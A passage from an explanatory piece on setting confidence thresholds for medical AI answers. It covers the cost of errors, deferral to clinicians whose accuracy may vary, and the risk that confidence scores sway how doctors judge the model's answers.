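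The harm from an error also varies. A wrong answer about which foods commonly cause allergies may do little harm, while a wrong dose of an opioid could kill someone. The threshold h/(h + b) differs between these cases, so a system would need to estimate the harm of an error as well as the probability that its answer is correct. Exams usually give every wrong answer the same penalty, and none of the predictors described here estimates how bad a particular error would be.

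The threshold rule itself changes when a withheld question goes to a clinician, who may also be wrong. Suppose that the clinician would be right with probability r, and that the clinician's time costs c. Using the model's answer is the better choice when

p > r − c/(h + b)

With h = 9b, c = b/2 and a clinician who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is again 90%. But questions that are difficult for the model may be difficult for clinicians too. If clinicians answer only 80% of the deferred questions correctly, the threshold falls to 75%, and deferring every answer with less than a 90% chance of being correct would replace some of the model's answers with worse ones. To set the threshold, a hospital would need to know how accurate its clinicians are on the questions the system defers, which the model's exam score doesn't measure.

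Clinicians might also respond to the scores in unhelpful ways. In the study of GPT-3.5's explanations, doctors were more likely to accept a diagnosis when it came with an explanation, and a high confidence score could have a similar effect. Bentegeac and colleagues and Testoni and Calixto both leave tests in clinical practice to future work. Researchers could show the model's answers to two groups of clinicians, give only one group the scores, and compare how often each group acted on a wrong answer or rejected a right one.
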